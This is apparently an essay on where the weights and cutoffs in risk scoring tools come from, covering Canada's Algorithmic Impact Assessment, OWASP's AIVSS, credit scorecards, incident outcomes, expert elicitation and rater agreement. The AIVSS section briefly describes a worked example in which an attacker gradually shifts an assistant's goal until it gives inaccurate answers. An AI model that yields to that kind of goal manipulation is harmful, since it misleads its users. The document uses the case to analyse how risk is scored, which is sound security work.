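The code is public, and the README by the Government of Canada explains that the name of each answer ends in its weight, so "item1-3" is worth 3 points. The README does not describe the deduction or the rounding. An auditor with a borderline project should therefore read the scoring function in the version the department used, or test it. The auditor could test the rounding by entering answers that add up to exactly 85 in the online questionnaire, which anyone can fill in as often as they like and which keeps all answers on the user's own computer.

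#### Percentages that stay while the points change

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has revised the questions in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* but kept the rule for the deduction. An earlier edition had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, with the same 80 per cent threshold and 15 per cent deduction.

| Section | Maximum points, earlier edition | Maximum points, May 2026 |
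|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | 42 | 52 |
| Data | 44 | 55 |
| All risk questions | 126 | 169 |
| All mitigation questions | 46 | 77 |

Because the cutoffs are percentages of the maximum score, every added risk question raises the number of points a project needs to reach each level. If Level III began above 50 per cent in the earlier edition, as it does now, a project needed 64 points to reach it, compared with about 85 now. A project that scored 66 points under the old questions would fall to Level II unless the revision added about 20 points to its score. The new questions may well add that much for most systems, but somebody has to check, for instance by scoring a sample of old projects under both editions.

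The published assessments suggest that such changes have already affected results. Another of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a second system that prioritises claim recalculations. It is at Level II with a raw score of 27, while the benefits model described above is at Level I with a higher score of 30. With the current bands, 27 points can be Level II only if the maximum is below 108, and 30 points can be Level I only if it is above 115. The two projects must have used questionnaires with different maximums, unless the bands changed. A reader who compared the levels without checking the versions would conclude that the first system is riskier, which the scores do not support.

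People outside government can freely reuse the questionnaire under an open-source licence, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page, and OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019) lists it as a tool that people can adapt and apply elsewhere. A city that adopted it would also inherit the 80 and 15 per cent figures, and should label both as borrowed from the questionnaire's drafters, who originally chose them.

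### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates security flaws in AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through other software. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to the project lead's announcement (Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that acts by itself, so a score starts from the flaw's CVSS 4.0 rating and adds an uplift for what the agent can do.

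The assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, access to tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictable behaviour, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. The formula is:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat value
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation value, rounded to one decimal place

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal through conversation until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 (Low). The assessor gives a full point each to language, context, unpredictability, opacity, memory and self-modification, half a point to autonomy and nothing to the rest, for a sum of 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. With no mitigation, the total is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and raises the rating to High.

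| Number | Value | Label | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 0 to 10 | Borrowed; the CVSS 4.0 ranking came from expert comparisons | CVSS supplies the technical severity |
| Factor weights | Equal | Chosen by the drafters | None |
| Credit for a partial factor | 0.5 | Chosen by the drafters | None |
| Threat value | 1.00 if attackers use the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists, 0.50 if neither | Chosen by the drafters | An argument for 0.97, none for 0.50 |
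| Mitigation value | 1.00 for none or weak, 0.83 for partial, 0.67 for strong | Chosen by the drafters | An argument for having a floor, none for placing it at 0.67 |
| Cutoffs between bands | 4.0, 7.0, 9.0 | Borrowed from CVSS | Consistency with CVSS |

OWASP argues for 0.97 on the grounds that attackers can quickly turn a demonstration into an attack on an agent, often just by typing instructions, so the value should be almost as high as for a flaw already under attack. That is plausible, and the difference between 0.97 and 1.00 barely matters. The 0.50 matters more, because the assistant's flaw would score 4.7, in the Medium band, if nobody had published an exploit for it.

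The equal weights are hard to reconcile with another part of the same document, where OWASP lists the factors that most influence each type of risk. For goal manipulation, these are language, autonomy, unpredictability and context, yet the formula gives memory as much weight as language. OWASP also surveyed contributors, but the survey provides no basis for the weights because it asked them to rank the ten risks, not the ten factors.

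#### How much the chosen numbers decide

Rearranging the formula shows how much of a score comes from the drafters' numbers. If k is the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat value, the score before mitigation equals (1 − k) × CVSS + 10k. In the assistant example k is 0.63, so only 37 per cent of the CVSS score counts, and the agent's characteristics add 6.3 points however trivial the flaw is.

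Once the factors add up to 7.5, with the default threat value of 0.97, k is 0.73 and every unmitigated flaw scores at least 7.3, which makes it High or Critical even if its CVSS score is close to zero. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples have a factor sum of 7.5 or more, and all ten end up High or Critical. These ratings may be right for agents with that much freedom, but they result from how the formula is built, not from records of what happened to such agents.

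The mitigation value has an equally large effect in the other direction. Scores before mitigation can't exceed 10, so a flaw with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7, which is Medium. One example, an attack on an agent that directs other agents, has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 10.0. With strong mitigation it would score 6.7, below the CVSS score that OWASP describes as the floor for the risk. If the drafters had chosen 0.70 instead of 0.67, the same flaw would have scored 7.0 and been rated High. The value for partial mitigation, 0.83, is about halfway between 0.67 and 1.00, which suggests that the drafters were spacing the values evenly more than estimating how well partial mitigation works.

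OWASP calls the 0.67 a "provisional anchor" that emerged from "framework design consensus". It tells assessors not to treat the value as permanent and plans to calibrate it when organisations report how well their mitigations work. It also warns that AIVSS scores are not directly comparable to CVSS scores, which undercuts the reason for borrowing the bands. A cutoff of 7.0 does not mean the same level of risk on both scales.

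#### How a provisional value hardens

For the assistant example and others like it, a good record would identify 0.67 as the drafters' choice, give the version and date, and state what evidence would change the number. OWASP's document contains most of that, but its other parts present the number as settled.

The report format in the document's appendix is a schema, a set of rules that software uses to check whether a report is valid. It accepts only 0.50, 0.97 and 1.00 as threat values. For mitigation it accepts any value from 0.67 to 1.00, so an organisation that found its controls cut risk by half could not enter 0.50. The format therefore rejects the data most likely to show that the 0.67 floor is too high, and the organisation would have to send that data to OWASP another way. The schema also has no field for the version of AIVSS used to calculate a score. If version 0.9 changes the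 floor, only the assessment date will distinguish old scores from new ones.

OWASP also proposes release gates, for which a risk classification committee would rate each agent High, Moderate or Low using AIVSS scores and its own judgement. The rating would determine how much testing the agent needs and whether it must go to a senior board before release. OWASP sets no AIVSS score at which a release must stop, so the committee can overrule the score. A company that wants a quick rule will probably use the borrowed 7.0 as its cutoff.

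Other frameworks already connect to AIVSS. OWASP published version 0.8 with a table matching it to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so that organisations can use the two together in compliance work. The document also maps its risks to a Cloud Security Alliance threat model and describes how its scores fit NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. OWASP (2025) named AIVSS among the efforts that its Top 10 for Agentic Applications maps to.

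These links are mostly between the names of the risks rather than the numbers, and a match between two lists of risks is not evidence for a multiplier. Similarly, OWASP does not count its own Top 10 as independent validation, because it derived that list from the AIVSS risk categories. But someone who sees AIVSS beside several known frameworks may assume that the 0.67 was checked for one of them. Tracing the number means checking, for each link, whether the value was tested, copied or never used in the other framework.

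### Adding the points up is a choice too

Both scores let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, and the provenance list should record that decision along with the numbers. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), a paper on the rights assessments that European law requires some organisations using AI to carry out, rejects such trade-offs. It accepts rating the risk to each right by likelihood and severity, but argues that the law treats each right separately, so a low risk to one cannot compensate for a high risk to another. For example, a credit-scoring system that discriminates does not become acceptable because it protects personal data well.

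The argument applies directly to Canada's tool, which adds points for rights, health, economic interests and data handling into one total. A defender can reply that the total only determines how much scrutiny a project gets, and that a department needs one answer to that question. This reply holds as long as nobody reads Level II as a finding that every right is safe. It is weaker for a project with severe effects on one right and few points elsewhere, because the low total will lead to a light review.

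*ChildAI-Gov* (Sigalapalli et al., 2026) uses a language model to rate the policies of educational software against children's rights. It gives safety and privacy a weight of 0.25 each, transparency 0.20, and autonomy and non-discrimination 0.15 each. A policy that scores 8 out of 10 on everything except privacy, where it scores 2, gets a total of 65 out of 100. If the 2 is for non-discrimination instead, the total is 71. The system also has rules that override the total. For example, if it detects a design that manipulates children, the verdict is "non-compliant" whatever the total.

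They label their weights "a transparent design choice rather than an optimised parameter". They say the heavier dimensions appear most often across existing frameworks and matter most for protecting children. The first reason is partly borrowing, since it turns how often other documents mention a topic into a weight. Drafters may mention privacy often because it has a long legal history, which is little indication of how much a bad privacy policy harms a child. Anyone who copies the 0.25 can at least see from the label that nobody measured it.

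## Defining the outcome and collecting cases

To change a weight's label from "chosen" to "measured", a drafter needs a set of past cases and a record of which ones went badly. Canada had no such record when it set the points for its questionnaire, nor did OWASP when it set the points for its score. Lenders had such records but took decades to start using them to set points.

### From loan officers to scorecards

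For most of the history of consumer credit, people decided applications by judgement. According to Durand's *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (1941), credit writers grouped the important factors under three C's: character, capacity and capital. Credit managers at department stores and mail-order firms asked applicants about their private affairs and noted how they dressed and behaved, according to Kiviat's *Credit Scoring in the United States* (2019).

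In the 1930s, the mail-order company Spiegel and some banks and finance companies began to score applicants on occupation, income, marital status, race and neighbourhood, and to give credit to anyone whose total passed a threshold. Like many AI checklists now, these systems used weights that their designers chose by judgment, and the designers' prejudices went into the numbers. Lenders still used race in the early 1970s. In one example from Kiviat, an applicant got 7 points for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and 0 for being black.

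For *How Risks Can Be Studied* (1941), a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US non-profit, the doctoral student David Durand asked lenders for roughly equal samples of good and bad loans and compared the borrowers. At one New England bank, 45.5 per cent of the good borrowers had worked in the same occupation for ten years or more, compared with 22 per cent of the bad ones.

Durand measured each factor with an "efficiency index". He took the groups of borrowers with worse-than-average results and subtracted their share of the good loans from their share of the bad ones. At the New England bank, borrowers with less than ten years in their occupation had 78 per cent of the bad loans and 54.5 per cent of the good, so the index was 23.5. The highest index in the study was 46, for the size of the down payment on a new car. Most factors scored below 20, and Durand advised treating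 anything under 10 as practically zero.

Lenders largely ignored the study. In the late 1950s William Fair and Earl Isaac, two operations researchers in California, wrote to 50 large lenders offering to build them a scoring system, and only one replied. By 1958 they had built that lender two scorecards, one for customers around St Louis and one for the rest of Missouri (Poon, 2007, *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*). By 1960 they had a system for all 800 of its offices.

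The first credit scorecards were printed cards that Fair and Isaac designed for clerks without calculators, who could look up the points for each answer and add them up but would have struggled to multiply. An AI checklist can look just as simple, but Fair and Isaac's analysts derived their points from repayment records, which they collected by visiting loan offices and sampling handwritten ledger cards.

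### The legal test for a scoring system

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976. The Federal Reserve wrote the rules, known as Regulation B, and had to settle when a lender could still count an applicant's age. It allowed age as a predictive factor only in a system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". According to CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the text kept by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over the rules in 2011, a system must meet four criteria:

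1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate applicants' creditworthiness with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping bad debts low.
3. Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as needed to keep it predictive.

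The regulation calls every other system "judgmental". Lenders may use a judgmental system, but with one they may consider age only in a more limited way. The three-item AI checklist from the first section would be judgmental, because nobody compared deployments that had incidents with those that had none.

Lenders have no fixed timetable for revalidation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the official interpretations, tells them to do it often enough to meet professional statistical standards. It suggests comparing the share of late payers at each score and checking whether recent applicants still resemble those in the validation data.

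A lender can also use a borrowed scoring system before it has enough loans to test it. Once it has enough, it must test the system on its own data, and a system that fails loses its legal status for that lender. This would be a good rule for AI checklists. A company that copies a trade association's checklist could call the points provisional and write down how many outcomes it will collect before deciding whether to keep them.

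The four criteria are still in force. The bureau's April 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), did not change them, but it rejected disparate-impact claims under the credit act and removed a warning in the official comments that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged for their effects. The changes took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

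The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued on 29 October to undo the changes. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that they object to ending disparate-impact liability, narrowing the ban on discouraging applicants and adding limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. They do not challenge the scoring definition. Under the new rule, a lender that uses age must still show that its scorecard predicts repayment, but an applicant can't use the credit act to challenge the scorecard only because it turns away more people from one group. For home loans, the Supreme Court has held that the separate Fair Housing Act allows such claims.

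### Turning bad loans into points

In theory, a bad loan is one that costs the lender more than it earns. But nobody can say exactly when a loan stops being profitable, so Durand asked banks to use events they could look up. A loan counted as bad if it was more than 90 days late, a co-signer had to pay after the bank demanded it, the bank took legal action, or the bank wrote the loan off.

The banks applied these criteria very differently. Loans where the borrower was very late but the bank had taken no further action made up 2 per cent of one bank's sample of bad loans and 90 per cent of another's. The second banker explained that he had few really bad loans to choose from, that many in his sample were less than 90 days late, and that some of the borrowers could still get new loans from the bank. Durand thought the bad loans were still clearly worse than the good ones, which was enough for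 comparing borrowers. It would not have been enough for estimating the risk of default, because "bad" meant something different at each bank.

A lender also needs a time window. For each loan, the analyst records what the lender knew at the application and what had happened by a later date. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) gives 18 to 24 months as the typical window for general credit scores. In Fair Isaac's figures, a bad account is at least 90 days late or has another serious mark such as a bankruptcy.

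If the window is too short, some loans counted as good will go bad later. Suppose 50 loans in 1,000 go bad within two years, but only 10 of them within six months. A lender that takes its second snapshot at six months will count the other 40 as good, which makes their borrowers' characteristics look safer than they are.

Suppose a lender has followed 10,000 loans for two years, and 400 went bad. The odds of a loan being good were 9,600 to 400, or 24 to 1. The lender sorts the loans by the answers to two questions on the application form.

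| Answer | Good loans | Bad loans | Odds of good to bad | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years in job | 2,400 | 200 | 12 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 9 years in job | 2,400 | 100 | 24 to 1 | 20 |
| 10 years or more in job | 4,800 | 100 | 48 to 1 | 40 |
| Missed a payment recently | 1,920 | 200 | 9.6 to 1 | 0 |
| No recent missed payment | 7,680 | 200 | 38.4 to 1 | 40 |

The lender has decided that 20 points should mean a doubling of the odds. Borrowers with two to nine years in their job have twice the odds of the newest workers, so they get 20 points. Those with no missed payment have four times the odds of those with one, which is two doublings, or 40 points. In general, the points for an answer are 20 times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its odds to the worst answer's odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a clerk can add up the points and still get the odds right.

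If the two questions give independent information, an applicant with no points has odds of 4.8 to 1, and each 20 points doubles them.

| Total points | Odds of good to bad | Share expected to go bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 to 1 | 17.2% |
| 20 | 9.6 to 1 | 9.4% |
| 40 | 19.2 to 1 | 5.0% |
| 60 | 38.4 to 1 | 2.5% |
| 80 | 76.8 to 1 | 1.3% |

The questions often overlap. People who have just changed jobs may also be the ones who miss payments, so adding both sets of points could count one problem twice. Lenders therefore usually estimate all the weights together with logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds from several factors at once and allows for the overlap between them.

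Even with the table, deciding whom to refuse remains a value judgement for the lender. The Federal Reserve Board found no universal threshold for acceptable risk, although many mortgage lenders have used the same cutoff of 620. But every lender using this scorecard knows what a point means. In the three-item AI checklist, acting without approval adds 3 points and facing the public adds 1, but nobody knows how many times likelier either makes an incident.

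### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender sees repayment only for the people it lent to, so it cannot know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The approved applicants are also a biased sample, because the lender chose people who seemed likely to repay.

This can make a useful factor look useless, as Durand warned. Suppose a bank lends to people with short job histories only if everything else about them is excellent. Those borrowers will then repay about as well as the rest, and job tenure will have a low efficiency index. The low index means that the bank should not give job tenure more weight, but not that it can stop asking about it.

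Lenders call their attempts to fill this gap reject inference. The options include:

- **Lending to some applicants below the cutoff.** The lender approves a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and watches what happens. This gives real outcomes, and the extra defaults are the price of the data.
- **Looking at other lenders' records.** Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau can show whether they paid. The loan may have had different terms, and people whom every lender refused remain invisible.
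- **Estimating from similar borrowers.** The analyst gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones, or assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted at some multiple of the approved rate.

The last option is the cheapest and the weakest. The statisticians David Hand and William Henley argued in 1993 that reject inference is unreliable unless the lender gets new information about the refused applicants or makes an assumption it cannot check from its own files. If a loan officer refused applicants for a reason not recorded on the form, reweighting the form's answers cannot recover that reason.

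AI checklists have the same gap, because a company never learns what a system it blocked would have done. Suppose 20 of 100 High-scoring proposals would lead to a serious incident if the company released them unchanged, and 8 of 100 Low-scoring ones would. The review board reads the High-scoring proposals and rejects 50, including 15 of the 20 dangerous ones.

| | Proposals | Would have had incidents | Released | Incidents observed | Observed rate |
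|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 20 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Low | 100 | 8 | 100 | 8 | 8% |

The High proposals were two and a half times as risky, but the difference shrank among the released systems because the board screened the proposals well. An analyst who looked only at the released systems would therefore conclude that the score hardly matters.

The problem is harder with AI than with loans because the board also changes what it approves. If the board requires an agent to ask permission before sending payments, the released system differs from the one the team scored. A company should therefore record the original score, the board's decision and any required changes for every proposal, including rejected ones. It can also ask whether another organisation deployed a product the company rejected, much as a lender checks a credit bureau for loans that rejected applicants got elsewhere.

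Random approval is harder to justify for AI systems than for loans. A bank that lends $500 to a doubtful applicant can lose $500, but a faulty medical system can harm people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Random approval may be reasonable for low-stakes tools whose errors are easy to reverse, such as a program that sorts meeting notes. For other systems, the company can test the rejected version in a sandbox, a copy cut off from real users and data, though this shows only how the system behaves in tests.

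### What counts as a bad AI deployment

Nobody has settled on an AI equivalent of "90 days late". Each of the four outcomes a checklist's owner is most likely to consider leaves something out.

| Outcome | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | Harm that someone noticed and disclosed | Harm that nobody noticed, traced to the system or made public |
| Overturned decisions | Cases where a person rejected the system's output | Errors that reviewers accepted, and systems with no reviewer |
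| Audit failures | Breaches of the rules that the auditor checked | Harm from systems that followed the rules |
| Successful test attacks | Weaknesses that testers found and exploited | Accidents, unfair decisions and attacks that nobody tried |

These gaps do more than shrink the sample. They can also make particular items on a checklist look better or worse than they are.

Public incident databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they hold mostly the more visible events, as *Toward AI epidemiology* points out. Suppose 1,000 public-facing deployments and 1,000 internal ones each have 10 serious incidents. Eight of the public incidents get reported because customers complain and journalists write about them, but only 2 of the internal ones do. The checklist item "Does it face the public?" then seems to multiply risk by four, although it has no effect on the true rate. The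 databases also don't count deployments that had no incident, so nobody can calculate a rate from them alone.

Overturned decisions are easier for an organisation to collect. *Toward AI epidemiology* proposes logging each case in which an expert explicitly contests an AI recommendation, along with the task and the risk level. The paper leaves the link between its scores and real outcomes to future work. A low override rate can mean that the system is accurate or that tired reviewers approve everything, and an override can itself be a mistake. The measure also fails for the item worth the most points in the three-item checklist, which is whether a system acts without a person's approval. Nobody can reject such a system's decisions before it acts, so the most autonomous systems would seem to have the best records.

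One advantage of using audit failures as the outcome is that auditors can examine every system, including those that have never caused harm. But the test becomes circular if auditors base their findings on the checklist scores. In the earlier example of a spreading checklist, auditors reported any unreviewed total of 3 or more as a failing. A study that used those reports as its outcome would find that high scores predict audit failures, but only because the auditors had used the scores to identify failures.

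Test attacks are the only one of the four outcomes that a company can collect before release, so they also cover the systems it rejects. But the results depend heavily on effort. A team with a week and a skilled attacker might break 19 of 20 systems, while a team with an afternoon might break 4. Testers need to give each system the same time, tools and goals, or the results will reflect differences in effort. Even then, a hiring tool can resist every attack and still wrongly screen out older applicants.

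For most governance checklists, serious incidents should be the main outcome, because the checklists exist to prevent them. Test attacks are a useful second outcome, which the analyst should report separately. A definition modelled on that of a bad loan might count a system as having had a serious incident if, within 12 months of release, it contributed to an injury, a financial loss above a stated amount, a disclosure of personal data, or a wrong decision about someone's rights that the organisation had to reverse.

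The person who applies the definition should not know the checklist score, since a reviewer who sees "High" may look harder for an incident. Someone must also search every deployment for incidents with the same effort, rather than wait for reports. A system released three months ago with no incidents should not be counted as a good outcome yet, because one may still occur. If the team replaces the underlying model or gives the system new powers during the observation window, the old score no longer describes the system, so that window should end and a new one should begin with a new score.

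### How many deployments a test needs

If one deployment in 200 has a serious incident within the year, the rule of thumb of at least 100 cases with the outcome requires following 100 × 200 = 20,000 deployments. If 500 companies that each release 40 a year pooled their records, they could reach that number in one year, but only if they used the same checklist and the same definition of an incident. The banks in Durand's study did not share a definition of a bad loan.

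Building a scorecard from scratch takes more cases. The Federal Reserve Board cites a traditional rule of thumb of at least 1,500 bad loans, although some developers use fewer. At one incident per 200 deployments, collecting 1,500 incidents would require 300,000 deployments.

Smaller samples can make deployments look safer than they are. If one deployment in 200 has a serious incident each year, a company with 200 deployments has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in a given year. Even if the rate were three in 200, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. A board that sees no serious incidents in a year has therefore learned very little about whether its cutoff is in the right place.

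Durand's method of equal samples can save a lot of scoring work. The companies could score all 100 deployments that had incidents and a random 200 that did not, rather than all 20,000, using only what the teams knew at release. Suppose 60 per cent of the systems with incidents act without approval, compared with 30 per cent of those without incidents. The ratio is 2, and multiplying it by the overall incident rate of 0.5 per cent gives an estimated risk of 1 per cent for systems that act without approval. But the companies would still have to run and monitor all 20,000 deployments to find the 100 incidents and the overall rate.

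Testers could also choose a more common outcome, as lenders did when they counted late payments instead of waiting for final losses. If one deployment in 20 has to be switched off or rolled back for any safety reason, collecting 100 cases would take about 2,000 deployments. This test would show whether the score predicts shutdowns and rollbacks. The score may not predict serious incidents as well, because some of them probably have different causes. For example, a team could roll back a chatbot many times for rudeness without learning anything about what causes a rare leak of medical records.

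### Asking experts about rare incidents

A company that can't wait for 20,000 deployments can ask experts for estimates and record them to check later. It is better to ask how many of 1,000 deployments that act without approval will have a serious incident within a year, and how many of 1,000 that don't. Asking "How many points should autonomy get?" makes experts guess at the drafters' scale. If the answers are 8 and 2, the first group has about four times the odds of a serious incident, so autonomy earns 2 points on a scale where each point doubles the odds.

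The experts should answer separately, before they see the provisional number, and give a range as well as a best guess. In the Delphi method, a facilitator then shows everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can revise. The facilitator keeps every answer as a record to support labeling the weight "elicited".

The simplest way to combine the answers is to average them, which gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst who developed his method at Delft University of Technology, weights the experts by how well they do on a test. He mixes the real questions with about ten seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the facilitator knows or will soon learn. For each question, experts give three numbers: a low one that, in their judgement, the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle one it is equally likely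 to fall above or below, and a high one it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

Each expert then gets two scores. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, nine in ten true answers should fall inside the expert's ranges, and half should fall on each side of the middle estimates. The accuracy score, which Cooke calls calibration, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern at least as much as the actual expert did. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert cannot do well by saying "between 0 and 100 per cent" every time. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cutoff.

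| Expert | True answers inside the range | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Chance that more than 1 in 100 autonomous systems has an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 41% | 60% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0 | 90% |
| C | 9 of 10 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 59% | 20% |

Expert B sounds the most certain but gives ranges that are far too narrow. The plain average of the three answers in the last column is 57 per cent, while the average using Cooke's weights is 36 per cent.

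The best evidence for the method comes from studies that hold back some seed questions. In a 2017 review of 33 studies, Abigail Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested the combined estimates on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that multiplies accuracy by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand.

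In the same review, however, the performance-weighted estimates were less statistically accurate on the held-back questions than the equally weighted ones. They scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower. Someone setting a cutoff for rare, serious harm may prefer the wider, safer ranges. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested performance weighting by holding back one seed question at a time, and found no significant advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it.

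Nuclear engineers can write seed questions from decades of records on pumps and valves, but few organisations have comparable records on AI deployments. A facilitator could ask what share of last year's deployments the company rolled back, or how many of 50 test attacks succeeded against a particular system. But nobody has shown that people who answer such questions well are also good at estimating how often rare incidents happen, such as those that occur once in 200 deployments. It therefore makes sense to calculate both the plain average of the experts' estimates and the average weighted by their seed-question scores, then check whether any checklist weight or cutoff changes. If none does, the company can use the plain average. If the two averages would send different systems to the board, the drafters should publish both results and collect outcomes for those systems first.

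## Testing the ratings and the weights

An organisation can check whether its reviewers agree, without waiting for an incident, by having two of them rate the same deployments separately and comparing their answers. Testing weights takes more work, but it has been done in medicine, where experts chose the points for some clinical scores and researchers later checked those points against data from thousands of patients.

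### Whether two raters agree

Emergency doctors use the HEART score to estimate the risk that a patient with chest pain has a serious heart problem. It adds up points for five items, and a patient with 3 points or fewer can usually go home without further tests. In *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians* (Mosley, Davis and Truax, 2025), a supervising doctor and a trainee scored the same 75 patients without conferring.

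| | Trainee: 3 or less | Trainee: 4 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: 3 or less | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Supervisor: 4 or more | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 23 | 52 | 75 |

The two doctors put 61 patients, or 81 per cent, on the same side of the cutoff. If they had assigned low and high scores at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed 55 per cent of the time (27/75 × 23/75 + 48/75 × 52/75). Kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, is (0.81 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 0.58. For the other 14 patients, the choice between discharge and more tests depended on which doctor did the scoring.

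The paper reports a kappa of 0.26 as agreement at the cutoff, which doesn't match these counts. That value is about what the exact scores would give if the two doctors wrote down the same number for 28 of the 75 patients. Both kinds of kappa are useful, but anyone who publishes one should say whether it measures agreement on the exact score or at the cutoff.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Two reviewers who agree on 90 of 100 deployments get a kappa of 0.80 if their Low and High ratings are evenly balanced. If they both rate 90 deployments High and disagree on the other ten, with each rating five of them High, they still agree on 90, but kappa falls slightly below zero. Each reviewer rates 95 of the 100 deployments High, so chance alone would produce about 90 per cent agreement. A tester should pick cases from every band and publish the table of ratings next to the kappa.

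Recording the answer to each item also shows where raters disagree. In the first phase of the HEART study, the doctors wrote down only a total. In the second, they filled in a form with the criteria for each item. Paired doctors scored on opposite sides of the cutoff for 12 of 50 patients in the first phase and 2 of 25 in the second, but that is too few patients to show that the form helped. The forms did show that trainees gave more points than their supervisors for the heart tracing (ECG) in 7 of the 25 cases and for the patient's history in 6, so those are the definitions to rewrite first.

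### How consistently people score CVSS

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience of the system each rated four security flaws from a set of eight. The researchers first asked experts which questions cause arguments, then chose common types of flaw that raise those questions. The results therefore show how far raters diverge on the hard parts of CVSS 3.1, not on all of it.

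| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over the network or through a local file? | Malicious PDF opened in Chrome | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| The same | Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Local, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Must a user do something for the attack to work? | Script hidden in a link | Yes, 76% | 0.25 |
| The same | Script stored on a web page | Yes, 58% | 0.02 |
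| Does the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component? | Five different flaws | No, about 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The agreement figure is Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would produce. It is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the answers are as spread out as random ones. With a 58 to 42 split, two raters picked at random would agree 51 per cent of the time, just above the 50 per cent expected if they had answered by tossing coins.

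The effect on the score depends on the combination of answers. The official CVSS examples rate the Acrobat flaw as "local" and "does not spread", which gives a score of 7.8.

| | Damage does not spread | Damage spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Local file | 7.8 (High) | 8.6 (High) |
| Network | 8.8 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |

Raters who disagree with the official answer on only one of the two questions still rate the flaw High, but those who disagree on both rate it Critical. If the two answers were unrelated, about one rater in six would disagree on both.

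Individual raters were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, mixed in with two new ones. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 fell in a different severity band from the original, 24 lower and 27 higher, and 68 per cent of the participants changed the band of at least one flaw. Since the changes went about equally in both directions, the raters had not become stricter or more lenient overall.

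Neither years of using CVSS nor attending FIRST's training course had a measurable effect on how often raters gave the official answers. Raters who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, as did those who could answer questions about it, but all the personal factors together explained only 12 per cent of the differences between raters. About 30 per cent of the raters had never read the documentation. The raters worked from short descriptions, whereas analysts at work usually know more about a flaw and often have a colleague review their score, so agreement in practice may be higher.

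This is a reason to put definitions next to the questions in an AI checklist rather than look for more senior reviewers. For example, "Does the system act without a person's approval?" could become "Can the system send, pay, publish or delete anything before a person has approved that specific action?" Under the new wording, an agent that sends emails without approval clearly gets a "yes", even if its manager has thirty seconds to recall them.

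Reviewers should also answer every item before they see the total. One participant in the CVSS study thought a weakness deserved a low score and arbitrarily chose "physical access" as the attack route to get one. When raters work backward from a score like this, their answers can match only because they already agreed on the result.

### HEART: points from experience

The Dutch cardiologist Jacob Six and his colleagues chose the HEART items and points based on clinical experience and the medical literature. They wanted a score that doctors could add up in their heads. The thesis *The HEART score for chest pain patients* calls the weights "arbitrarily chosen".

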